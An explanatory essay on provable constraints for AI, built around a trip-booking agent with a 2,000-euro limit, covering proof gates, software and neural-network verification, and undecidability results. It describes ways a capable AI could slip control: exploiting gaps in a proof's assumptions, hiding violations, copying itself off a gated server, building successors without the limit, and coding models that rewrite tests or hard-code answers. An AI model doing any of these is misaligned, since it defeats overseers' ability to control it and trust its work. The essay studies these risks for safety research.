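# Can a mathematical proof constrain a more powerful AI system?

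## The idea and the argument for it

A provable constraint is a rule for a computer system's behaviour, backed by a mathematical proof that the system follows it. A stronger version of the idea appears in discussions of AI safety, where an AI system would have a proved constraint at its core that any other system with its own goals, even a much more capable one, would have to respect. This is attractive because a correct proof stays correct however clever the other system is, while most safeguards weaken as that system gets cleverer.

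Work along these lines goes back about two decades. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed hardware that runs only code with a proof of compliance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gathered this and related proposals into one research programme. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presented a system in which an AI agent must supply a proof before each action.

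### The terms, on one example

Suppose a family asks an AI agent to arrange a three-night trip, and their only rule is that the agent must never commit more than 2,000 euros. This simplifies an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, which also has rules about passports and hotel ratings.

The agent is an *optimizer*, a system that searches for the actions or designs that score best by some objective. Here the objective might be how much the family will enjoy the trip. Schmidhuber writes such a goal in a general form, as the expected sum of all future rewards:

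u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

where r is the reward at each time step, t is the present, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the average over what might happen, given the present state of the machine and its surroundings. A more capable optimizer finds plans with a higher score. It is also more likely to find plans that nobody had in mind, such as a "deposit" that never appears in the records as a payment.

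A *constraint* is a condition that must hold throughout the system's operation, whatever else the system pursues. The 2,000-euro limit is a constraint, not part of the score. A trip for 2,001 euros violates it, however good the trip is, while trips for 800 and 1,900 euros satisfy it equally.

A *specification* is the constraint written as an exact statement in a formal language. In the travel contract, the budget clause is x.spent ≤ 2000, where x is the record of the task. The clause must hold at every instant. Its meaning depends on what counts as "spent". The English rule leaves unclear whether a refundable deposit counts, or how to treat a fee that the hotel adds at checkout. Ciliberto and colleagues count commitments, including fees, so money counts as spent from the moment the agent promises it.

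The proof is about a *model*, which is a formal description of what the system's actions can do. A simple model of booking a room for at most m euros would be that if the total before the booking is s, the total during and after it is between s and s + m. The range includes s because the booking may fail.

A *proof* is a finite chain of steps from stated axioms to a statement, and a program can check each step. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and proposes a second room for at most 700. Under the model, the new total is at most 900 + 700 = 1,600 euros, which is within the 2,000 limit, so the booking preserves the constraint. If the agent then proposes a third room for up to 500 euros, the total could reach 2,100 euros under the model. The statement "this booking preserves the constraint" is then false, so even a very capable agent cannot produce a valid proof of it.

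The same reasoning can cover a whole run of the program, however long. Write Safe(s) for "the total in state s is at most 2,000". Two facts are enough:

- Safe holds in the starting state, where the total is zero.
- For every state s, every action a that the program may take in s, and every state s′ that the model allows as a result, Safe(s) implies Safe(s′).

By mathematical induction, Safe then holds after any number of actions, and nobody has to predict which actions the agent will pick.

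The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects a proposed proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Any hope of constraining a system more capable than its makers depends on this difference between finding and checking. The system can search for the proof, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, an AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker.

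A checker is *sound* if it never accepts something false or forbidden, and *complete* if it never rejects something true or permitted. A program that rejects every booking is sound, but the family can't book anything, and one that accepts every booking is complete but enforces nothing. Safety requires soundness, whereas a checker's incompleteness makes it less useful. For example, if a room might carry a fee of up to 50 euros, a cautious model counts all 50, and the agent may lose a booking that would have stayed within the limit.

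The last element is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work as assumed for a proof to establish anything about the running system. It includes the checker, the axioms, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the hardware and the model. If the agent has committed 1,960 euros and the city charges a 60-euro tourist tax that the model omits, the family owes 2,020 euros even though every proof is still correct.

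### Five premises

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worried particularly about systems that change themselves. Even if developers tested the agent on thousands of trips, each change would still carry some chance of error, and over many changes the chances add up. If every rewrite of the trip agent carried an independent risk of, to invent a figure, one in a thousand of losing the spending limit, the limit would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. Proofs add no significant separate risk at each step if their axioms are true, so a long chain of proved changes is about as reliable as a short one.

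From there the argument to the bold conclusion needs five premises:

1. Someone can write the constraint formally, as a specification.
2. Someone can prove that the program that actually runs satisfies the specification.
3. What holds in the model holds in the world.
4. The constraint survives self-modification and the building of successors. (A *successor* is a system that an agent builds or turns itself into, usually a more capable one.)
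5. The other optimizer either can act only through the checked system or has a reason to comply.

Therefore the other optimizer must respect the constraint.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. A spending limit is one of the easiest cases for premise 1, because money comes in numbers. "Do not mislead the family about the hotel" is much harder. Premise 2 fails if the proof concerns one version of the program and the family's computer runs another, or if the program is too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. Premise 3 fails in the tourist tax example. No proof can itself establish that premise because, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, a proof connects a system to a model of it, not the model to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues include this limitation in their definition of a safety guarantee, which always holds relative to a stated model. Premise 4 fails if the agent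 writes a faster version of itself and the new code leaves out the spending limit.

Premise 5 is the only one about anyone else. The other four concern the constrained system, its descendants and the world they act in. If engineers ensured that premises 1 to 4 held, the family's trip agent would never overspend, now or after any upgrade, but the software that sets the hotel's prices would be no more constrained than before.

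### Where the other optimizer stands

The plausibility of premise 5 depends on the other optimizer's position, and people who discuss the idea can easily have different cases in mind.

The more powerful system may be an agent whose actions pass through a gate. A *gate* is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed action or update, and a *proof gate* accepts only when given a valid proof. The trip agent might come from a travel agency that earns a commission from certain expensive hotels, and it might be far better at bargaining and logic than anyone in the family. The budget still holds if the agent has no payment card and every booking goes through the gate. In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent runs in an isolated environment and can reach the outside only through the tools named in the contract. Extra capability then helps the agent find a better trip for 2,000 euros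 or find harder proofs.

The more powerful system may instead be a successor. After the holiday, the trip agent writes an improved version of itself for next year. The old proof was about different code, so it doesn't apply to the new program. For the limit to carry over, either a gate must cover updates as well as bookings, or the old agent must require the limit when it designs the new one.

The more powerful system may instead be an independent agent that only sees the proof. The hotel's pricing agent, for example, runs on its own servers and has its own bank account. It can read the proof, run the checker and confirm that the trip agent will never commit more than 2,000 euros, but the proof does not cover the pricing agent's own program.

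These positions can change. If a gated agent copies itself to an outside server, it becomes an independent agent, and the gate then controls only the copy that stayed behind.

### Inability, disposition and incentive

An optimizer might keep within the limit because it has no way to exceed it, as with a prepaid card that holds 2,000 euros. That is inability. It might be able to overspend but have a decision procedure that rules overspending out, which is a matter of disposition. Or it might overspend if that paid, and hold back because it would lose more than it gained. In that case incentive does the work, and a rough condition for compliance is

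g < p × L

where g is the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows. Suppose the agency's agent would earn a 300-euro commission by going over budget, and faces a 1,000-euro penalty with a 20 percent chance of discovery. The expected loss is 200 euros, so on these terms it breaks the rule.

Familiar ways of controlling AI agents rely on disposition, incentive or inability. Training shapes an agent's disposition, but Ciliberto and colleagues object that it can make compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. Contract law relies on incentives. It works tolerably well for people and companies, but the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person liable for a breach, and a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to avoid one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose making violation physically impossible, so that compliance does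 not depend on fear of a court.

Greater capability strains incentive, inability and disposition in different ways. A better optimizer may hide its violations more skilfully, which lowers p. It may also find actions that the designers left out of the model, and so be able to do things they thought it could not. Disposition need not weaken as capability grows, but a more capable system has more ways to rewrite itself, and whether it would keep a rule it could delete is an open question. Roughly, a gate relies on inability, a successor has to inherit a disposition, and an independent agent usually needs an incentive unless it already has a suitable disposition.

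A proof is a string of symbols, so it cannot by itself constrain an agent. If someone removes the gate and gives the trip agent a credit card, the agent can book a 5,000-euro suite, even though the theorem about the gate is still true.

No system can do what is provably impossible, but the proof shows only that the total never exceeds 2,000 euros if the trusted base is as assumed. No optimizer, however capable, can make that conditional statement false, but it can look for circumstances in which the assumption fails, and a strong optimizer with something to gain will search hard for them.

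MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a post from October 2013, describes two ways that security proofs have failed in cryptography. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only if they could factor a very large number, and cryptographers called the system "provably secure". Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. This didn't refute Rabin's theorem, because the attack used a move that his formal account of the attacker had left out. The second failure was a digital signature scheme published in 2007, which other researchers broke in 2009 because its four-page security proof contained an undetected error. Machine checking is a good defence against errors of that kind, but it does very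 little against attacks like Rivest's, because a checker doesn't test whether the assumptions describe the real attacker.

A proof's effect depends on the mechanism around it. At the gate, the proof determines which bookings go through, but the agent is bound because it has no other access to the money. When the trip agent builds a successor, a proof can show that the new version still has the old limit, but this helps only if the builder cares about the limit or a gate requires it. The hotel's pricing agent learns from the proof that holding out for 2,300 euros from this customer is pointless, so it may lower its price or sell the room to someone else. It respects the limit in the sense that it plans around it, as it would with a customer who had no money. But it has not adopted the limit, and can still spend its own money as it likes.

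## What has been proved about real programs and neural networks

Premise 2 requires a proof about the program that actually runs. Engineers know how to produce one for ordinary software, and their basic tool is the induction from the last section. Induction is harder to apply than it looked there, because real programs work in stages.

### Proving the spending limit

Suppose the trip agent cannot book a room in a single step. It asks a hotel for a room at up to m euros, and the hotel answers later. The booking program keeps two numbers: c, the money already committed, and h, the money on hold for requests that are still open. Both start at zero, and the program can do three things:

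- Request: if m ≥ 0 and c + h + m ≤ 2000, send the request and add m to h.
- Confirm: when the hotel accepts at a price p, with 0 ≤ p ≤ m, subtract m from h and add p to c.
- Cancel: when the hotel declines, subtract m from h.

The family only needs c ≤ 2,000, but induction on this condition alone can't prove it. Induction requires showing that the condition holds at the start and that no action breaks it. When c = 1,900 and h = 500, the condition holds, but a confirmation at 500 euros raises the total to 2,400. The program can never reach that state, because it would have refused the 500-euro request. The induction step still has to cover every state that satisfies the condition, including those the program can't reach.

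The remedy is to prove something stronger. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In this program c + h ≤ 2000 is one:

- At the start, c + h = 0.
- After a request, the new sum is c + h + m, and the program has just tested that this is at most 2,000.
- After a confirmation, the new sum is (c + p) + (h − m) = (c + h) − (m − p), which is no larger than before because p ≤ m.
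- After a cancellation, the new sum is (c + h) − m, which is also no larger.

By induction, c + h ≤ 2,000 after any number of actions. The open requests that add up to h are never negative, so c is also at most 2,000. Much of the work in verification is finding a condition strong enough that if it holds before a step, it also holds after it, and no method can find one for every program.

This proof is about whole numbers of unlimited size, whereas a computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits. Suppose the program counts in cents and uses 32 bits, so that the largest number is 2,147,483,647 and anything beyond it wraps round to a negative value. If one cent is already committed, a request for 2,147,483,647 cents gives a sum of −2,147,483,648. That is below 200,000, so the test passes, and the agent asks for a room at up to 21 million euros. The proof is still correct, but a guarantee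 about the running program needs a proof that uses the machine's arithmetic, as well as evidence that the instructions the processor executes do what the program text says.

### What full verification has cost

The best-known proof at that level of detail concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls memory and decides which other programs may communicate. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and was written in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs people write in it. The team spent about 20 person-years on the proof, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Testing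 had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked. Xavier Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. A proof like this removes the need to assume that the compiler works. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), roughly three quarters of which were proof.

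At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of C would take about 2,300 person-years. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold at that size, but it explains why verified software is uncommon. Yao (2026) observes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified cryptography, kernels and compilers are in use today, but that the expert effort each one required keeps formal verification rare in production.

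### Where verified software has failed

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool generated random valid C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

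CompCert also produced wrong code, but the errors came from outside the proof. Some came from the front end, the part that first reads the C source, which nobody had verified yet. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could emit a value too large for its 16-bit field. The testers found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, where the other compilers had many. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 about six CPU-years of testing had turned up no wrong code in CompCert's development version.

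In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep several computers consistent with one another even when messages go missing. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified core to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. One bug could lose data if the program crashed while saving its state. Another made the tools report success when the prover had crashed.

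Sixteen bugs in three prototypes is a small sample, and the team looked hardest where it expected trouble. Still, in both studies, proof removed the errors within its scope, and the remaining errors were concentrated in the trusted base, the parts that the proof assumes are correct. This helps engineers who worry about accidents, because they know where to test. The same team built a testing kit aimed at those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But an optimizer searching for a way around a constraint can use the same assumptions to find where the constraint might fail.

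### The lesson from "provably secure" encryption

Luke Muehlhauser drew a general conclusion from cryptography in the 2013 MIRI post. The last section described two of his cases, Rivest's attack on Rabin's system and the signature scheme with an error in its proof. He also argued that Rabin's theorem was conditional from the start, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Someone who found a fast factoring method could read every message encrypted with Rabin's system, and the theorem would still be true.

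Muehlhauser also describes attacks that exploit the physical machine. A computer draws power and gives off radiation while it decrypts, and statistical analysis of either can sometimes reveal the key. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages from failed attempts.

Muehlhauser argues from such cases that no system is provably secure in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the formal requirements cover everything that matters or that a long proof is free of mistakes. The same doubts apply to software described as provably safe and to any AI described as provably friendly. He thinks the problem is worst for friendliness, because specifying it involves a good deal of philosophy.

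He still wants the proofs. He thinks a system as complex as a friendly AI might work with a correctness proof and definitely won't work without one. The post supports the first claim well but offers little support for the second, and plenty of unproved software works tolerably. The second claim is more plausible for a system that faces a determined adversary or rewrites itself many times.

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects anecdotes from the history of mathematics, concludes that published proofs often contain errors but the theorems usually turn out to be true. It includes a second-hand remark from an editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that perhaps half the proofs of new results were plainly wrong, although most of the results were right. Mathematicians seem to have good instincts about what is true, but relying on those instincts for safety proofs would be unwise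 because an opponent needs only one false theorem.

Machine checking catches nearly all such mistakes if the checker is correct, but checkers have had errors too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, meaning one that could let a false statement through. Users rarely run into these bugs by accident, but a system trying to get a bad program accepted might look for one. The remedies are to keep the checker small, to run a second checker written independently, or to verify the checker, as Sozeau and colleagues did for a large part of Coq's.

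### Proofs written by AI systems

The cost figures for seL4 and CompCert date from when people wrote nearly every line. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could do this work, giving them formal specifications and asking for a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for Rust. They succeeded on 27 percent in Lean, a proof assistant that needs the argument spelled out in more detail.

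Yao took 423 of the Lean specifications and changed the procedure so that the model could search Lean's mathematical library, see the checker's error messages and try again, with up to 50 model calls per task. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, solved 95.0 percent. This result is not directly comparable with the 27 percent, since both the tasks and the method differ. The method seems to have mattered a great deal. When Yao repeated the original procedure with newer models, the closed American ones did about as well as before unless they used extended reasoning.

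Max Tegmark, whose proposal depends on this technology, supervised Yao, but Lean checked each proof, so the result doesn't rest on anyone's opinion. A more serious reservation is that the tasks are separate and fairly short. The seL4 team had to prove about 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, so changing one part of the code can require new proofs about other parts. Success rates on short tasks therefore can't be used to estimate how many person-years it would take to verify a kernel, and Yao calls for harder tests drawn from modern code.

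The source of a proof makes no difference to its validity. Yao notes that coding models sometimes change the tests or hard-code the expected answers so that a program appears to work. A proof checker rejects such tricks unless the specification is too weak to exclude them. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) had already combined an untrusted search with a trusted checker in *CryptOpt*, without a language model. A random search rearranges cryptographic code to make it faster, and a verified program checks that the new version computes the same function as the old one, so nobody has to trust the search.

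### Why neural networks are harder

The booking program has three actions and an invariant that fits on one line. The agent that decides which hotels to try would be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem for a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs:

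for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S.

Many networks use units called ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). Each unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Fixing which units are active makes the whole network a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

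Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this difficulty is not limited to one method, because finding a violation is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed answer can be checked quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also as hard as any other problem in NP. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

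Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each y equals 1 if at least one of the three terms in its clause is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the y's, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies every clause. A fast way to decide whether the network can reach that output would therefore also be a fast way to solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

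Inputs to a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs a part that excludes them. The 2017 paper computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, but x = ½ gives 0, which is allowed. If every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied and the network accepts puzzles that have no solution. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) pointed out flaws in the proof and repaired it. One condition that works is max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½, which for inputs from 0 to 1 holds only at the two ends. The theorem is true although its original proof was faulty, much as one would expect from the essay on mathematical errors.

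The result means that people may not always be able to rely on a powerful system to find proofs for them to check. A violation is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the bad input. But there is no known kind of certificate for the absence of violations that is always short, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. For some networks, even the shortest proof of safety may be too long for any system to write down, however capable it is.

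That is the worst case, and actual networks are often easier to verify. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, Reluplex is fast because it delays deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, among other things, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also checked how much an input could change without changing the network's advice. For one input, checking the smallest of five neighbourhoods around it took 6 seconds, and checking the largest took about four hours. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

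### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give a picture of the field nine years later. Thirteen tools attempted problems such as these:

| What the network does | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies that a controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | From every safe state in a bounded region, the next state is also safe |
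| Sorts sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the right class |
| Gives collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout given ranges of position and speed |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays in range, or moves the right way as a reading changes |
| Recognises images, with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
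| Recognises images, with the older VGG-16 design | 138 million | The answer stays the same if selected pixels change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is a large advance on 2017, although researchers in the field propose the problems and keep them within reach of the tools. In an experiment on 60,000 tests of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left about 5 percent unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. The classifiers' designers had trained them to be easy to certify, but the guarantees were still partial. One network classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify its answer for only 66 percent.

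The controllers in the top row are the most similar to the booking program, because the proof is again by induction, showing that a system that is safe now will still be safe after the next step. This method works for learned components, but the systems in that row have between two and six numbers in their state.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors on record, although an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote it for its developers in two months. When a tool reports that a property holds, it doesn't have to supply a proof that a small independent checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. Until tools supply them, users must trust the whole verifier. They must also trust the network's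 arithmetic, since many tools model the network with exact real numbers while the network itself computes with rounded ones.

### Small changes and harm

Many of the competition's properties are forms of local robustness, which for an input x and a distance ε requires that

for every x′ within ε of x, the network gives the same answer for x′ as for x.

Suppose the trip agent uses a network to read room prices from photographs of a hotel's price list, and it reads one price as 180 euros. A robustness proof would show that slight changes to the photograph's pixels cannot change that reading. The true price could still be 480 euros, in which case the network would misread the slightly changed photographs too. The proof applies only to this photograph and slightly altered versions of it, and it doesn't cover what the agent does with the price.

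A proof that a system never causes harm would have to cover every input the system could ever receive, over a whole sequence of actions, and what those actions lead to in the world. It would therefore need a definition of harm and a model of the world as well as a description of the network. Proofs of local robustness don't establish this, however many there are, because each covers one small region of inputs and the inputs between those regions remain uncovered.

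The number of possible inputs alone makes proof difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a property that should hold for all texts up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 pieces. A verifier that can only feed texts to the model and read its answers may have to try every one, because any untested text could violate the property. The work becomes manageable if the set of inputs has a structure that the verifier can exploit, such as all texts that fit a certain grammar. Designers could also force the network's output to change only gradually as its input changes. The paper objects that the resulting bounds get looser with every layer, and that such smoothness prevents the sharp switching a network needs to carry out an algorithm.

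Methods for small neighbourhoods of inputs have been applied to parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed guaranteed bounds for attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word counts, in the first two layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, far smaller than current ones. The test used five inputs and a small neighbourhood around each. Bounds on what a layer attends to do not establish what an agent will do.

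### Proof by way of understanding

Understanding how a network works might make it possible to avoid the enormous case analysis. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out.) They trained very small transformers, with one layer of attention, to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the transformers' answers are correct.

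A list of four numbers with 64 possible values each has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can prove how well the network performs by running it on all of them. The length of such a proof grows exponentially with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Many of the strategies save work by using facts about how the network picks out the largest number. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and the more faithful that understanding was, the better the limit they could prove.

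Noise was the obstacle, because a trained network follows its neat algorithm only approximately, and a short proof has to assume the worst about each small deviation. In practice the deviations largely cancel, but in the proof they accumulate from one part of the network to the next, until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues saw this as a key challenge for the approach, and they encountered it in networks with a single layer. The guarantees were also about accuracy, and being right 98 percent of the time would not satisfy a rule that something must never happen.

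Tegmark and Omohundro propose having a neural network learn how to do a task, then using AI tools to turn what it has learned into ordinary code with a proof. They expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose workings they consider far too messy to verify easily. They argue that a network's great advantage is in learning, because training can improve it through many small adjustments. Once it has learned the task, the network is only one of many ways to run the computation, so replacing it with conventional code should not reduce performance.

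They describe two ways to get the algorithm a model has learned. The model could write it as code directly, as a person writes down a method, but they worry that explaining all of its own skills this way may take human-level intelligence, which could be too late for safety. Or a second AI with full access to the model's network could work out the algorithm by examining the network.

Extracting a program from inside a trained network has worked on small problems. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that takes a network that processes a sequence step by step, reduces it to a machine with a finite number of states and searches for formulas that reproduce its behaviour. On 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, MIPS produced correct Python code for 32. Each of these tasks has a short, exact program to recover, and nobody has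 done the same for a whole language model.

There may be no such program for reading a photographed price list. Even if a tool extracted some code, someone would have to decide what to verify it against. Code proved to match the network would repeat the network's mistakes, and proving that the code reads prices correctly would require a formal definition of a correct reading of a photograph. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that the conversion does not reduce performance has not been tested on tasks like this.

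The family's spending limit does not depend on any of this. The three-action booking program can be proved correct as it stands, no matter how large the network that decides which requests to make. Muehlhauser's post mentions a similar arrangement for advanced AI, in which only the top layer of control is simple enough to prove things about.

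## What no checker can decide

The booking program was easy to prove correct because its designers kept it small and chose an invariant for it. Suppose instead that the family receives a finished program, perhaps from a much more capable AI system, and wants to know whether it will ever commit more than 2,000 euros. No checker can accept every program, always give an answer, and be both sound and complete. Alan Turing found the reason in 1936.

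### The halting argument

The halting problem is to decide, for a given program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a program H could do this correctly in every case. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite. If H reports that D halts, D enters an endless loop, and if H reports that D runs forever, D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist. (D needs access to its own text, which a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees.)

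The same difficulty affects the spending limit. Take any computation C that has no access to money, and write this program:

1. Run C.
2. If C stops, book a suite for 5,000 euros.

The program breaks the limit if C halts and keeps it if C runs forever. A checker that could tell whether any given program keeps the limit would therefore solve the halting problem.

For example, C could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The program keeps the limit if and only if the conjecture is true, so the checker would have to settle the conjecture to give an answer.

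If C halts, anyone can find out by running the program on a simulated booking system until the suite appears. If C never halts, running the program can't establish that, because C could still halt later. Running programs this way will therefore eventually expose every unsafe one, but it will leave some safe ones unconfirmed.

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice showed that this limit applies to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. This result, Rice's theorem, means that no program can correctly decide such a property for all programs. For example, a checker can easily tell whether a program's text contains the word "suite", but no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever book a suite.

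### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any person. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D, the state of the world, would harm people, and a control program that lets R run only if the answer is no. Their proof is the same as the one about the suite, with harm in place of overspending. A program called HaltHarm runs an arbitrary computation and then carries out an action that harms people, so deciding whether HaltHarm is harmful means deciding whether the computation halts. They conclude that containment is incomputable and that, at best, the error rate can be very small but never zero.

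The proof is correct as a statement about all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that people want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had dismissed restricted programs, arguing that problems like epidemics and climate change require general-purpose languages and the whole state of the world as input. CSER replied that the problems people want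 solved are not arbitrary either.

The trip agent suggests another answer. It can run any computation, including a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and we can still prove that it stays within budget, because it can spend money only through the three-action booking program. The agent can simulate any program, as the assumption requires, but it has no operation that overspends.

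Removing every operation that could cause harm is much harder. An agent that can only send text may still talk someone into doing damage, a risk that Alfonseca and colleagues raise. Their result therefore matters most when nobody can list the actions that would break a constraint.

The booking program is predictable because someone designed it to be, but other programs can be unpredictable even when they are short. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Turing machines (a very simple formal model of a computer) with only five states. In 2021, researchers believed that about 40 of these machines would run forever but still could not prove it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof in Coq, but the methods needed grow more complex without limit as the number of states rises.

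### Systems that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the class of systems to those built from a finite set of operations that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way, and each is guaranteed to have the property.

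A constraint can be expressed as a judge, a function J(i, o) that returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each result. This procedure would determine whether the system meets the constraint, but it is impractical. A page of text with 2,000 characters takes about 16,000 bits, so the checker would need 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ runs, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

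The fixed input length is essential here, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if halting were enough. Suppose a program reads a number n, runs C for n steps, and books the suite if C has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but it stays within the limit on every input only if C never halts, so a checker would again have to solve the halting problem.

Melo and colleagues prefer to apply the judge while the system runs. If the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts. This works for any system that halts, however complicated. The trip agent's default could be to book nothing. The filter slows every output, and the defaults make the system less useful. Every situation also needs an acceptable default, which is easy to find for the trip agent but much harder for an autopilot in mid-air. Melo and colleagues think the main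 practical difficulty is writing the judge.

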